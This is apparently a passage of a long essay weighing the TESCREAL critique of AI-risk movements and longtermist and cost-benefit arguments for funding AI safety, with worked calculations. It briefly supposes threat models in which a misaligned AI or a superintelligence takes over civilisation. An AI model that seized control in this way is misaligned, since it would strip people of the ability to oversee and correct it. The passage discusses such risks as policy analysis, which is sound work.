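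Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of every participant. Two politicians may both accept elections but want opposite things from the government they elect. Similarly, an effective altruist may be persuaded that advanced AI is dangerous but reject transhumanism. Brennan describes people who work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to malaria charities, and others who worry about AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. These are observations from inside the community, and Brennan gives no numbers, so they show that such people exist, but not how many there are.

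Brennan's list of assumptions also helps distinguish fear of AI from hope for it. Someone who fears losing control of AI has to think that machines could rival human minds and that this could happen soon enough to matter, but does not have to think that our descendants should settle the galaxy, the only item on the list that describes a utopia. Torres's account fits Yudkowsky, who wants that future and fears that AI will prevent it, but it does not fit someone who fears AI only because it might kill them.

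Critics who overlook this difference can produce strange groupings. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Geoffrey Hinton as "cyberlibertarians" who warn of an existential threat. But Kurzweil is best known for predicting that people will merge with machines by 2045 and be much better off. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called for governments to regulate AI, which libertarians usually oppose. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns more generally that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. People in the field do not agree on what AGI means.

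The label can also spread blame too widely. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres warns that some TESCREALists now call for policies that could raise the risk of nuclear war. The warning applies to Yudkowsky's proposal for enforcing a ban. The label also covers Andreessen, but he opposes any such ban, so it makes no sense to count the proposal against him.

Torres argues that transhumanists invented a secular religion, with AGI in the role of God. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that doing so is neither surprising nor sinister.

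### Prejudice and donors as grounds for grouping

Gebru and Torres quote prominent members of the movements on race and intelligence as evidence of discriminatory attitudes. These quotations are serious evidence about the people who wrote them. To show that prejudice makes the seven movements one ideology, a critic would also have to show that it is more common among their members than among comparable people, such as other engineers in Silicon Valley. Otherwise the movements might share it only because their members come from the same places.

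Shared funding is also limited evidence of a shared ideology. Gebru and Torres count both Moskovitz and Andreessen among the bundle's influential supporters, but effective altruists funded by Moskovitz often seek the regulation that Andreessen opposes. Brennan notes that Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, funds both causes that mainly help people alive now and causes that mainly help future people. A donor can fund two projects run by people who don't share a philosophy. Funding does matter to the argument when it determines which ideas survive, since people in a movement with one main donor have reason to keep that donor happy.

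### Conspiracy thinking and the case for a left futurism

James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticize the thesis from the left. In a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse the thesis's proponents of imagining a toxic, reactionary bundle of ideologies promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They say this style of analysis has a long history and always misleads.

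The charge of conspiracy thinking is only partly fair. A conspiracy theorist claims that people are coordinating in secret, whereas Gebru and Torres rely on published writings, public institutions and investments that journalists have reported. Bostrom never hid his part in founding the World Transhumanist Association. But some of Torres's language does sound conspiratorial, such as the claim that these ideologies have "infiltrated the highest echelons of power".

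Hughes and Sennesh's better argument is that Gebru and Torres ignore each philosophy's progressive wing. They share some of the pair's criticisms of these ideologies and of the elites who promote them, but point out that a socialist can want longer lives, better bodies and less drudgery for everyone. They fear that condemning all such hopes will discourage people from thinking about the future just when new technologies make it urgent. They call for a "left futurism" that would correct the flaws of these philosophies and offer a vision of liberation. They were still making the case in late 2025, in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*, which discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

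Hughes has a stake in this debate because he is a transhumanist and founded his institute with Bostrom. His career adds another tie to the network that Gebru and Torres describe, which supports their claim, but it also shows that someone can belong to that network without sharing the politics of Thiel or Andreessen.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same argument to the critics, grouping them under a single ideology called "R9PRESENTATIONALism". The acronym stands for 23 traits, from "relational" to "localist", which the post traces to Catholic and Anglican polemics against Calvinism. When a reader asked whether it was satire, the author replied seriously that critics such as Gebru and Torres draw on those religious assumptions, perhaps without knowing it.

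Few people will believe this, and their reasons for doubting it also apply to the weaker parts of the TESCREAL thesis. If resemblance between ideas were enough to establish descent, a writer could trace almost any group to almost any ancestor. One commenter argued that a list of niche ideas does not become a coherent thing because overlapping sets of people debate them. But the forum post cited no sources for its four centuries of history, while Gebru and Torres can name the people who moved from one movement to the next and say when. The parody therefore weakens their arguments from resemblance more than their evidence about the network.

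### Warnings that came before organised transhumanism

People worried about controlling machines long before the Extropians set up their mailing list. In 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the machines", a letter in which the novelist Samuel Butler suggested, half in jest, that machines were evolving faster than people and would come to rule them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the letter under Butler's pseudonym, Cellarius. Galton published *Hereditary Genius*, the book that laid the groundwork for eugenics, six years after the letter appeared.

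The computing pioneer Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a 1951 talk. He thought that machines, once they could think, would probably soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described in *Science* what researchers now call the alignment problem. He wrote that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His argument does not depend on human enhancement or on the size of future populations.

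I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose a machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design a better machine, which could design one better still.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

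These warnings are evidence against the claim that fear of AI comes only from the bundle. Turing, Wiener and Good came to fear AI by thinking about machines, decades before organised transhumanism existed. Good is weaker evidence than the other two, however, because he combined great hope with great fear, much as later transhumanists did. He opened his paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

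The early warnings also did not produce a research field. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) lists a few mathematicians who discussed such ideas from the 1950s onwards, including Good and Stanislaw Ulam, but says that the Singularity became widely popular only in the decade before 2012. It credits that popularity to Kurzweil's books and a small community that formed on the internet. Critics can therefore argue that transhumanists turned an old worry into a movement with institutes, donors and recruits, but not that nobody would have had the worry without transhumanism.

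### Leaders and followers

Gebru and Torres can answer much of this by saying that their thesis is about leaders. An ordinary effective altruist who has never heard of cosmism does not decide what DeepMind builds or which institutes a billionaire funds. The overlap between Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's careers is documented, as is Musk's move from warning about AGI to building it. A small group of leaders can also influence people who do not share their beliefs by choosing problems, defining terms and hiring people.

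This reply defends a narrower thesis than the one Torres usually states. The record supports the claim that a small, closely connected group, many of them hoping for a posthuman future, helped to start several of the organisations that now build AGI and study its dangers. In the reference entry, Torres goes much further, saying that the AGI race emerged "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". In 2023 Torres had accepted that Microsoft and Google were pursuing profit, and called the ideology the other, equally essential part of the explanation. To find out how much each part contributes, researchers would have to compare companies whose founders came from this network with companies whose founders did not, or look at decisions in which the pursuit of profit conflicted with the hope of utopia. Leaders' statements and records of their investments cannot settle the matter, because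 founders who want money from believers have a reason to profess the same beliefs.

Even a founder's sincere fear of AI may not come from the ideology. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse has not stopped members of the bundle from developing AGI, but instead drives them to develop it first. This plausibly describes people who warn about AGI and then start companies to build it. But they could act this way because they think AGI is coming regardless and their rivals would handle it worse, and a person can believe both without wishing to become posthuman.

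## The longtermist argument for reducing extinction risk, and the objections to it

Of the seven movements in the TESCREAL bundle, longtermism bears most directly on what AI safety researchers should work on. Longtermists argue that reducing the risk of human extinction does more good than almost anything else people could do with the same money or time:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
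2. If humanity survives, there could be vastly more of them than have lived so far.
3. What people do now can change the probability that humanity survives.
4. Therefore even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more, in expectation, than most ways of helping people alive today.

The conclusion also depends on two unlisted assumptions: that it is a great loss if happy people never come to exist, and that people should rank their options by expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Most objections are to these assumptions or to the estimates behind the second and third premises.

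### Bostrom's calculations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ per second. On these assumptions, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, so every second of delay in settling it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, he still estimated a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

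Bostrom concluded that "standard utilitarians" should put reducing existential risk first, although these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a ten-million-year delay. Someone who cares only about people alive now has more reason to hurry, because those people will die of old age if the technology comes late.

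In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated that an advanced civilisation could produce at least 10⁵² lives. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The calculation is:

- expected lives: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰
- cut in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
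- expected gain: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

The printed answer, "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", is 10²⁰ lives. Readers worked out in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that this is too low by a factor of ten billion. Torres repeated the printed answer in Current Affairs and paired it with a figure of 10⁵⁴ conscious beings, but Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ was for years of life.

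Correcting the mistake strengthens Bostrom's conclusion, but hardly anyone would change their mind because of it, since 10²⁰ lives already outweigh every present good. The argument therefore depends less on the exact figures than on whether people should multiply an enormous number by a tiny probability and act on the result.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, gave the argument its most careful form. They define strong longtermism, as a view about value, by two claims about the most important decisions people face today:

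1. Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future.
2. Every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The longtermist argument treats the far future as beginning about 100 years from now. It concerns decisions about how a society or a donor should spend money to do good, and which career a person should choose.

Greaves and MacAskill test the view by comparing spending on long-term risks with spending on bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate how many lives $100 would save, in expectation, if spent on reducing three long-term risks. Their main estimate of the number of future people is 10²⁴. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which assumes that people never leave Earth and that no machine is ever conscious.

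| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety beats bednets on all three estimates, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. The assumed risk is cautious, since the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent. But no survey or experiment supports the assumption about what $1 billion would achieve, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge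 that there is no hard quantitative evidence. They calculate that if the risk and the share prevented were both 0.001 per cent, and there were only 10¹⁴ future people, $100 would save just 0.001 lives. They find that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but accept that others may disagree. Someone who is cautious about the size of the future therefore has to be confident in the benefits of AI safety spending to accept strong longtermism.

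The first premise is also more contested outside philosophy than within it. Economists often discount future benefits simply because they are in the future. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a death in 1,000 years would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a death today. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, but in a survey of economists who specialise in the subject, only 38 per cent agreed that the rate should be zero.

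Another objection is that effects so far ahead may be impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. They also consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would not have thought of promoting science and might have spread Christianity by force instead. They reply that people can reserve some probability for possibilities they haven't thought of and still act rationally on what they know. This defends the rationality of longtermists, but medieval longtermists could have given the same defense and would still have done harm. The objection is weakest for extinction, because people can try to prevent it without knowing what future generations will need.

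### Would longtermists sacrifice the living?

Greaves and MacAskill hold that if 10¹⁴ people are to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. In Current Affairs, Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that slightly raises the probability that the 10¹⁴ future people will exist. Torres says they would have to flip a coin, because they value the two outcomes equally. On Bostrom's numbers, Torres argues, they would have to sacrifice billions of living people for an even smaller cut in risk.

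Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres thinks this outlook contains everything needed for a genocide in the name of future value.

This objection charges that longtermists would let people die, by spending money elsewhere, and that they would kill. Longtermists have much better answers to the second charge. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay by a longtermist who is not a utilitarian, points to the movement's work on moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which ethical theory is right has reason to avoid acts that most theories condemn, even if one theory recommends them. This reasoning protects people less well if that person weighs theories by how much is at stake under each, because a theory under which 10⁵² lives count will then outweigh all the others.

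Side constraints are a firmer safeguard. These are rules, such as the rule against killing innocent people, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the French Revolution's long-term benefits, if it had any, would not justify the guillotine, because constraints as serious as this one are absolute or nearly so, and because people can almost always achieve a similar long-term benefit without an atrocity. Longtermism does not supply these constraints, so a longtermist has to take them from another part of ethics.

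*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* also accuses Torres of quoting selectively. Torres left out the words "for standard utilitarians" from Bostrom's claim about priorities, and Bostrom is not a utilitarian. Torres also quoted Bostrom's remark that a recoverable collapse of civilisation would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but not the next sentence, which suggests that people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. These corrections are fair to Bostrom, but they don't change the conclusion for a reader who accepts the utilitarian premises.

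None of these replies answers the charge that longtermism lets people die, and strong longtermists largely accept it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, and no serious constraint or large personal sacrifice is involved, people ought to choose a near-best option. A donor who picks AI safety over bednets violates no constraint, so by this argument ought to pick it, even though some people who would have received the nets will die. Defenders reply that every choice between charities leaves out people the money could have helped. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds that longtermist causes received about $200 million a year when it appeared, while the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. Longtermists were deciding where a little extra money should go, rather than redirecting all of society's resources.

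Some philosophers accept that the far future has enormous value but deny that this creates a duty to reduce extinction risk. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant. Others hold that small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a very large loss to one person. On this view, buying a bednet that may save a child's life can take priority over donating to AI safety, which gives each future person only a tiny benefit.

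Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton in the Second World War could have a duty to fight even though his fighting made little difference to any other individual. But they concede that this case does not involve giving up the chance to save many identified people, as choosing not to fund bednets might. Karri Heikkinen argues that they have not shown such views to be clearly mistaken, and that strong longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to try to accommodate them.

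Torres also worries that people who think the whole future is at stake may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way, whatever their theory permits. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* answers that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm, and that many give to charity or avoid meat. The essay appeared before the collapse of FTX exposed fraud by the movement's best-known donor. One donor's crime does not show that longtermism leads to crime, but the good character of the movement's present members does little to guarantee that believers will not cause harm.

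### Gambling on tiny probabilities

Longtermists can also answer Torres by refusing to sacrifice anyone for a minute chance of an enormous benefit. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it favours such gambles whenever the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider this problem one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

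Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in a 2020 paper that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose someone has a guaranteed benefit and can swap it for a slightly less probable but much larger one. The swap looks sensible, and so does the next one on the same terms. After enough swaps, the person is left with a minuscule chance of a gigantic prize. To avoid this, they have to refuse a swap at some point, and so have to say that no prize, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in probability. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

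Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the relevant probabilities may not be so small. They estimate that society could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000 for $1 billion. By comparison, cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't generally consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. But a single donor who gave $10,000 would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by only one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that small.

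A longtermist who uses this defence has to give up Bostrom's 2013 calculation, which depends on a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk. They can still argue for large, organised efforts that have a realistic chance of working. That argument is easier to defend against Torres, but it needs evidence that particular programmes reduce particular risks, however large the future population is estimated to be.

### Total utilitarianism and the repugnant conclusion

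The argument also depends on how bad it is for people never to exist. A total utilitarian counts all the happiness they would have had as a loss. In the 1980s, the philosopher Derek Parfit found a disturbing consequence of this view, which he called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each with a wellbeing of 100, would have a total wellbeing of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a wellbeing of 1, would have a total of two trillion, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the second population. This implies that a vast future population could count as a great success even if everyone in it had a dreary life.

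*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* argues that every theory of population ethics has highly counterintuitive results, so one strange result cannot refute a theory. For example, someone who judges a world by its average wellbeing would have to approve of adding tormented people to a world where everyone is in even greater torment. This argument shows that total utilitarianism's rivals also have problems, but it gives an undecided person no reason to prefer total utilitarianism or to base all their charitable giving on it.

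The main rival to this argument is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction harms only the people alive at the time. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case for preventing extinction may then fail, and turn to disasters that leave a large population alive. A dictator could use superintelligence to make a tyranny permanent, or a misaligned AI could take over and run civilisation for its own ends. Many beings would live in the future whether or not such a disaster happened, so improving their lives would be good even if creating them was not.

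This reply preserves strong longtermism but changes its recommendation from preventing extinction to preventing a bad future that lasts. The reply does not work on the strictest person-affecting views, which imply that two futures containing different people cannot be compared. Greaves and MacAskill consider that implication implausible. Their example of an AI takeover works only if AI systems can be conscious and matter morally, because the later population might consist almost entirely of such systems. The example of a permanent dictatorship does not depend on this, because a dictator might want human subjects.

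The philosopher Alice Crary, who wrote *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, rejects the impartial standpoint from which all these theories compare populations.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) is an unusual critique because it grants longtermists both total utilitarianism and expected value reasoning. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that even on these assumptions, reducing existential risk may not have astronomical value, and that higher estimates of the risk make reducing it less valuable.

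His simplest model gives each century of human life the value *v* and assumes that humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in every century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Counting only the centuries that humanity survives, the future is worth

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

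The sum follows from the rule that *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + … equals *x*/(1 − *x*) when *x* is between 0 and 1. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving each century is 0.8, and the future is worth 0.8/0.2, or four centuries. If the risk never falls below that level, there is almost no chance of the populations that Bostrom imagined.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If they survive, they have this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

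*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, a gain of half a century's value. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it for this century gains the same amount, from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. A higher risk makes catastrophe more probable but also makes the future shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk would gain only *v*. Cutting it by one percentage point, from 20 per cent, is worth 0.05*v*, or five years of civilisation at its present value, whereas Bostrom had thought a cut of that size worth a delay of ten million years.

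A century of human life is still very valuable. If *v* is ten billion lives and *r* is 20 per cent, Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that spending $1 billion to cut risk by one in 100,000 saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100. AI safety then saves twice as many lives per dollar as bednets, instead of 40 trillion times as many. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten, as Ord believes, rather than one in a thousand, the expected number rises to five lives per $100. AI safety could still be an excellent use of money, but the case for it would depend on how dangerous AI is and how much spending can reduce that danger.

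Thorstad also considers versions of the model that are more favourable to longtermism. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5*v*. If value stays constant but the risk is cut by a tenth in every century, the gain is about 0.56*v*.

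The longtermist answer with the best chance of restoring astronomical value is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can already destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control their technology. If humanity gets through it, the risk may fall sharply, and surviving the present century would then open the way to an extremely long future. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if it stays at 20 per cent for some time and then drops:

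| Risk per century after the drop | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The answer therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on surviving Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive Saturday, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

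Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in extinction risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they do not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so fast. The economic researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on a clean environment. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates this century's risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six. A colony on Mars probably would not stop a superintelligence that could take over the Earth.

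Doubting these reasons is not enough to defeat the longtermist answer, because even a small chance that they are right can add a lot of expected value. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Suppose someone sees only a 1 per cent chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to one in a million per century. In that scenario, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 16,000*v*, so a 1 per cent chance of it contributes 160*v* to the expected value. Thorstad's low figures therefore hold only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will never fall so far.

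The reply also suggests that the constant risk may be much lower than the 0.1 per cent per year that some economists use. A lower risk would make a cut of one percentage point more valuable, but in Thorstad's simple model it would not change the value of halving the risk. Thorstad's later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), argues that three common errors inflate longtermists' estimates, and that correcting them might undermine the case for making existential risk a priority.

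Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself might end the danger. A superintelligence that shared human goals could perhaps prevent wars, engineered pandemics and further dangerous inventions for as long as civilisation lasted. Current Affairs quotes Tallinn telling an interviewer that if people get AI right, "all the other risks" become much more manageable. On this view, the technology that longtermists fear most is also the best hope of a future long enough to justify their calculations. People who fear AI but do not expect it to make the world permanently safe need another reason to think that the risk will fall.

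## Whether the case for AI safety needs longtermism

The case for AI safety can be made without any premise about future people, because it can rest on the claims that advanced AI might soon kill everyone and that it is bad for living people to die.

Whether these claims are enough depends on the conclusion they are meant to support. "Governments should pay for research on AI safety" needs much less support than "AI safety is the best use of a donor's money" or "companies should delay advanced AI for decades".

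### Counting only the people alive now

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If some policy lowered the probability that AI kills them all by one percentage point, say from 10 to 9 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be

8.2 billion × 0.01 = 82 million.

That is more people than die from all causes in a year. The calculation gives no weight to anyone not yet born. It assumes, however, that the catastrophe would happen within the lifetimes of people now living and leave no survivors. It also assumes that the policy works, and cutting the risk by a whole percentage point would be a very large achievement.

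Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, urged effective altruists to argue for AI safety by appealing to the danger to people alive today. He cited a forecast that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, and pointed out that anyone under about 50 therefore had reason to fear for their own life. Effective altruists were instead asking newcomers whether they valued people in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Alexander thought this started a needless argument, because longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the next hundred years would nearly always support the same projects.

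Alexander had to invent a choice to make longtermists disagree with people who ignore future generations. One option would certainly lift a billion people out of poverty, and the other would have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would much prefer the chance of preventing the war. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

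Alexander also compared AI safety with global health on cost. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save at least 7,000 people alive today in expectation, and he estimated that the best global health charities could save that many for about $30 million. A safety project is therefore more cost-effective if it achieves the same cut for less than $30 million. He expected that this sum could reduce the risk by much more, but gave no evidence.

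On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in a million would cost $100 million. Malaria nets would save about three times as many living people for the same money. If the risk is as high as Ord believes and money prevents the same share of it, AI safety would save about thirty times as many living people as nets. A longtermist can rank AI safety above nets on either estimate, but someone who counts only people alive today can do so only on Ord's.

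Alexander's appeal to self-interest gives people a reason to want AI safety work done but hardly any reason to do it themselves, since a researcher who cuts the risk by one in a million barely improves their own chance of survival. Researchers also have to care about other people, but caring about people alive today is enough.

### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the methods that US agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and argue as follows:

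1. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17 per cent chance of at least one global catastrophe. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 per cent in the next one.
2. For less than $400 billion, the US government could pay for a decade of measures that would cut that decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
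3. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, the cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays at once, receives the benefit only after ten years, and discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

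The $7 million is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The measures are therefore worth their cost even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. With figures they consider more realistic, including a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

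The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a great many worlds that resemble ours in every respect we are sure of, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That figure is a guess, though it may be a reasonable one, and it covers all the measures together, not just those for AI. Most of the money would go to preparing for pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. At the prices in the fourth step, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about one in 65,000. That is a low threshold, but the paper gives no separate estimate for AI to show whether the spending would meet it.

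A critic could also object that the argument still relies on longtermists' estimates, even without their values, because the risks in the first step come from Ord. Shulman and Thornley also cite a survey of machine-learning researchers, who gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI, but they acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey of this kind changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Someone who distrusts Ord's numbers therefore has reason to distrust the result, whatever value they place on future people.

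Even if the estimates are right, these measures cost more per life saved than malaria nets. Cutting the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million people worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each. That is very cheap for a government that values a citizen's life at $7 million, but it is 20 times the cost of saving a life with nets. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore show that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes without showing that donors should choose this cause over global health.

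Shulman and Thornley also argue that voters would throw out a longtermist government. Such a government would keep spending on reducing existential risk well past the point where more spending helped people alive today. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks to build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would remove almost as much existential risk as a longtermist policy would. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to pay for refuges, which do little for people alive today.

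### How long to wait for safer AI

The two views differ on delaying AI. Spending on safety costs taxpayers money, but delaying AI could lead to more deaths if advanced AI would cure diseases that now kill people.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that safe AI would immediately end nearly all deaths, and that unsafe AI would kill everyone. A year's delay would then mean about 60 million more deaths, while each percentage point reduction in risk would save 82 million lives in expectation. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore accept the delay if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60/82). This assumes that all deaths are equally bad. It also slightly overstates the deaths caused by waiting, because an unsafe AI would not have saved anyone.

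If we also count the 10¹⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate, each percentage point of risk amounts to a trillion lives lost in expectation, and the year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 0.00006 percentage points. The threshold would be even lower with the larger populations in Bostrom's astronomical-value calculation.

The result also depends on how much good AI would do. Suppose AI would add only ten years to each living person's life, and people have about 40 years left on average without it. If AI were delayed by a year, 60 million people would lose ten years each, or 600 million years of life in total. In an extinction, 8.2 billion people would lose 50 years each, or 410 billion years. The threshold then falls to about 0.15 percentage points.

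| Who counts, and what safe AI would do | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Living people; AI ends nearly all deaths | 0.7 points |
| Living people; AI ends half of all deaths | 0.4 points |
| Living people; AI adds ten years to each life | 0.15 points |
| Living people and 10¹⁴ future people; AI ends nearly all deaths | 0.00006 points |

Gebru and Torres put transhumanism and longtermism in the same bundle, but the two views favor different speeds of AI development. The hope of radically longer lives is a reason to hurry, while concern for future generations is a reason to wait. Someone who holds neither view has less reason to hurry than a transhumanist and less reason to wait than a longtermist.

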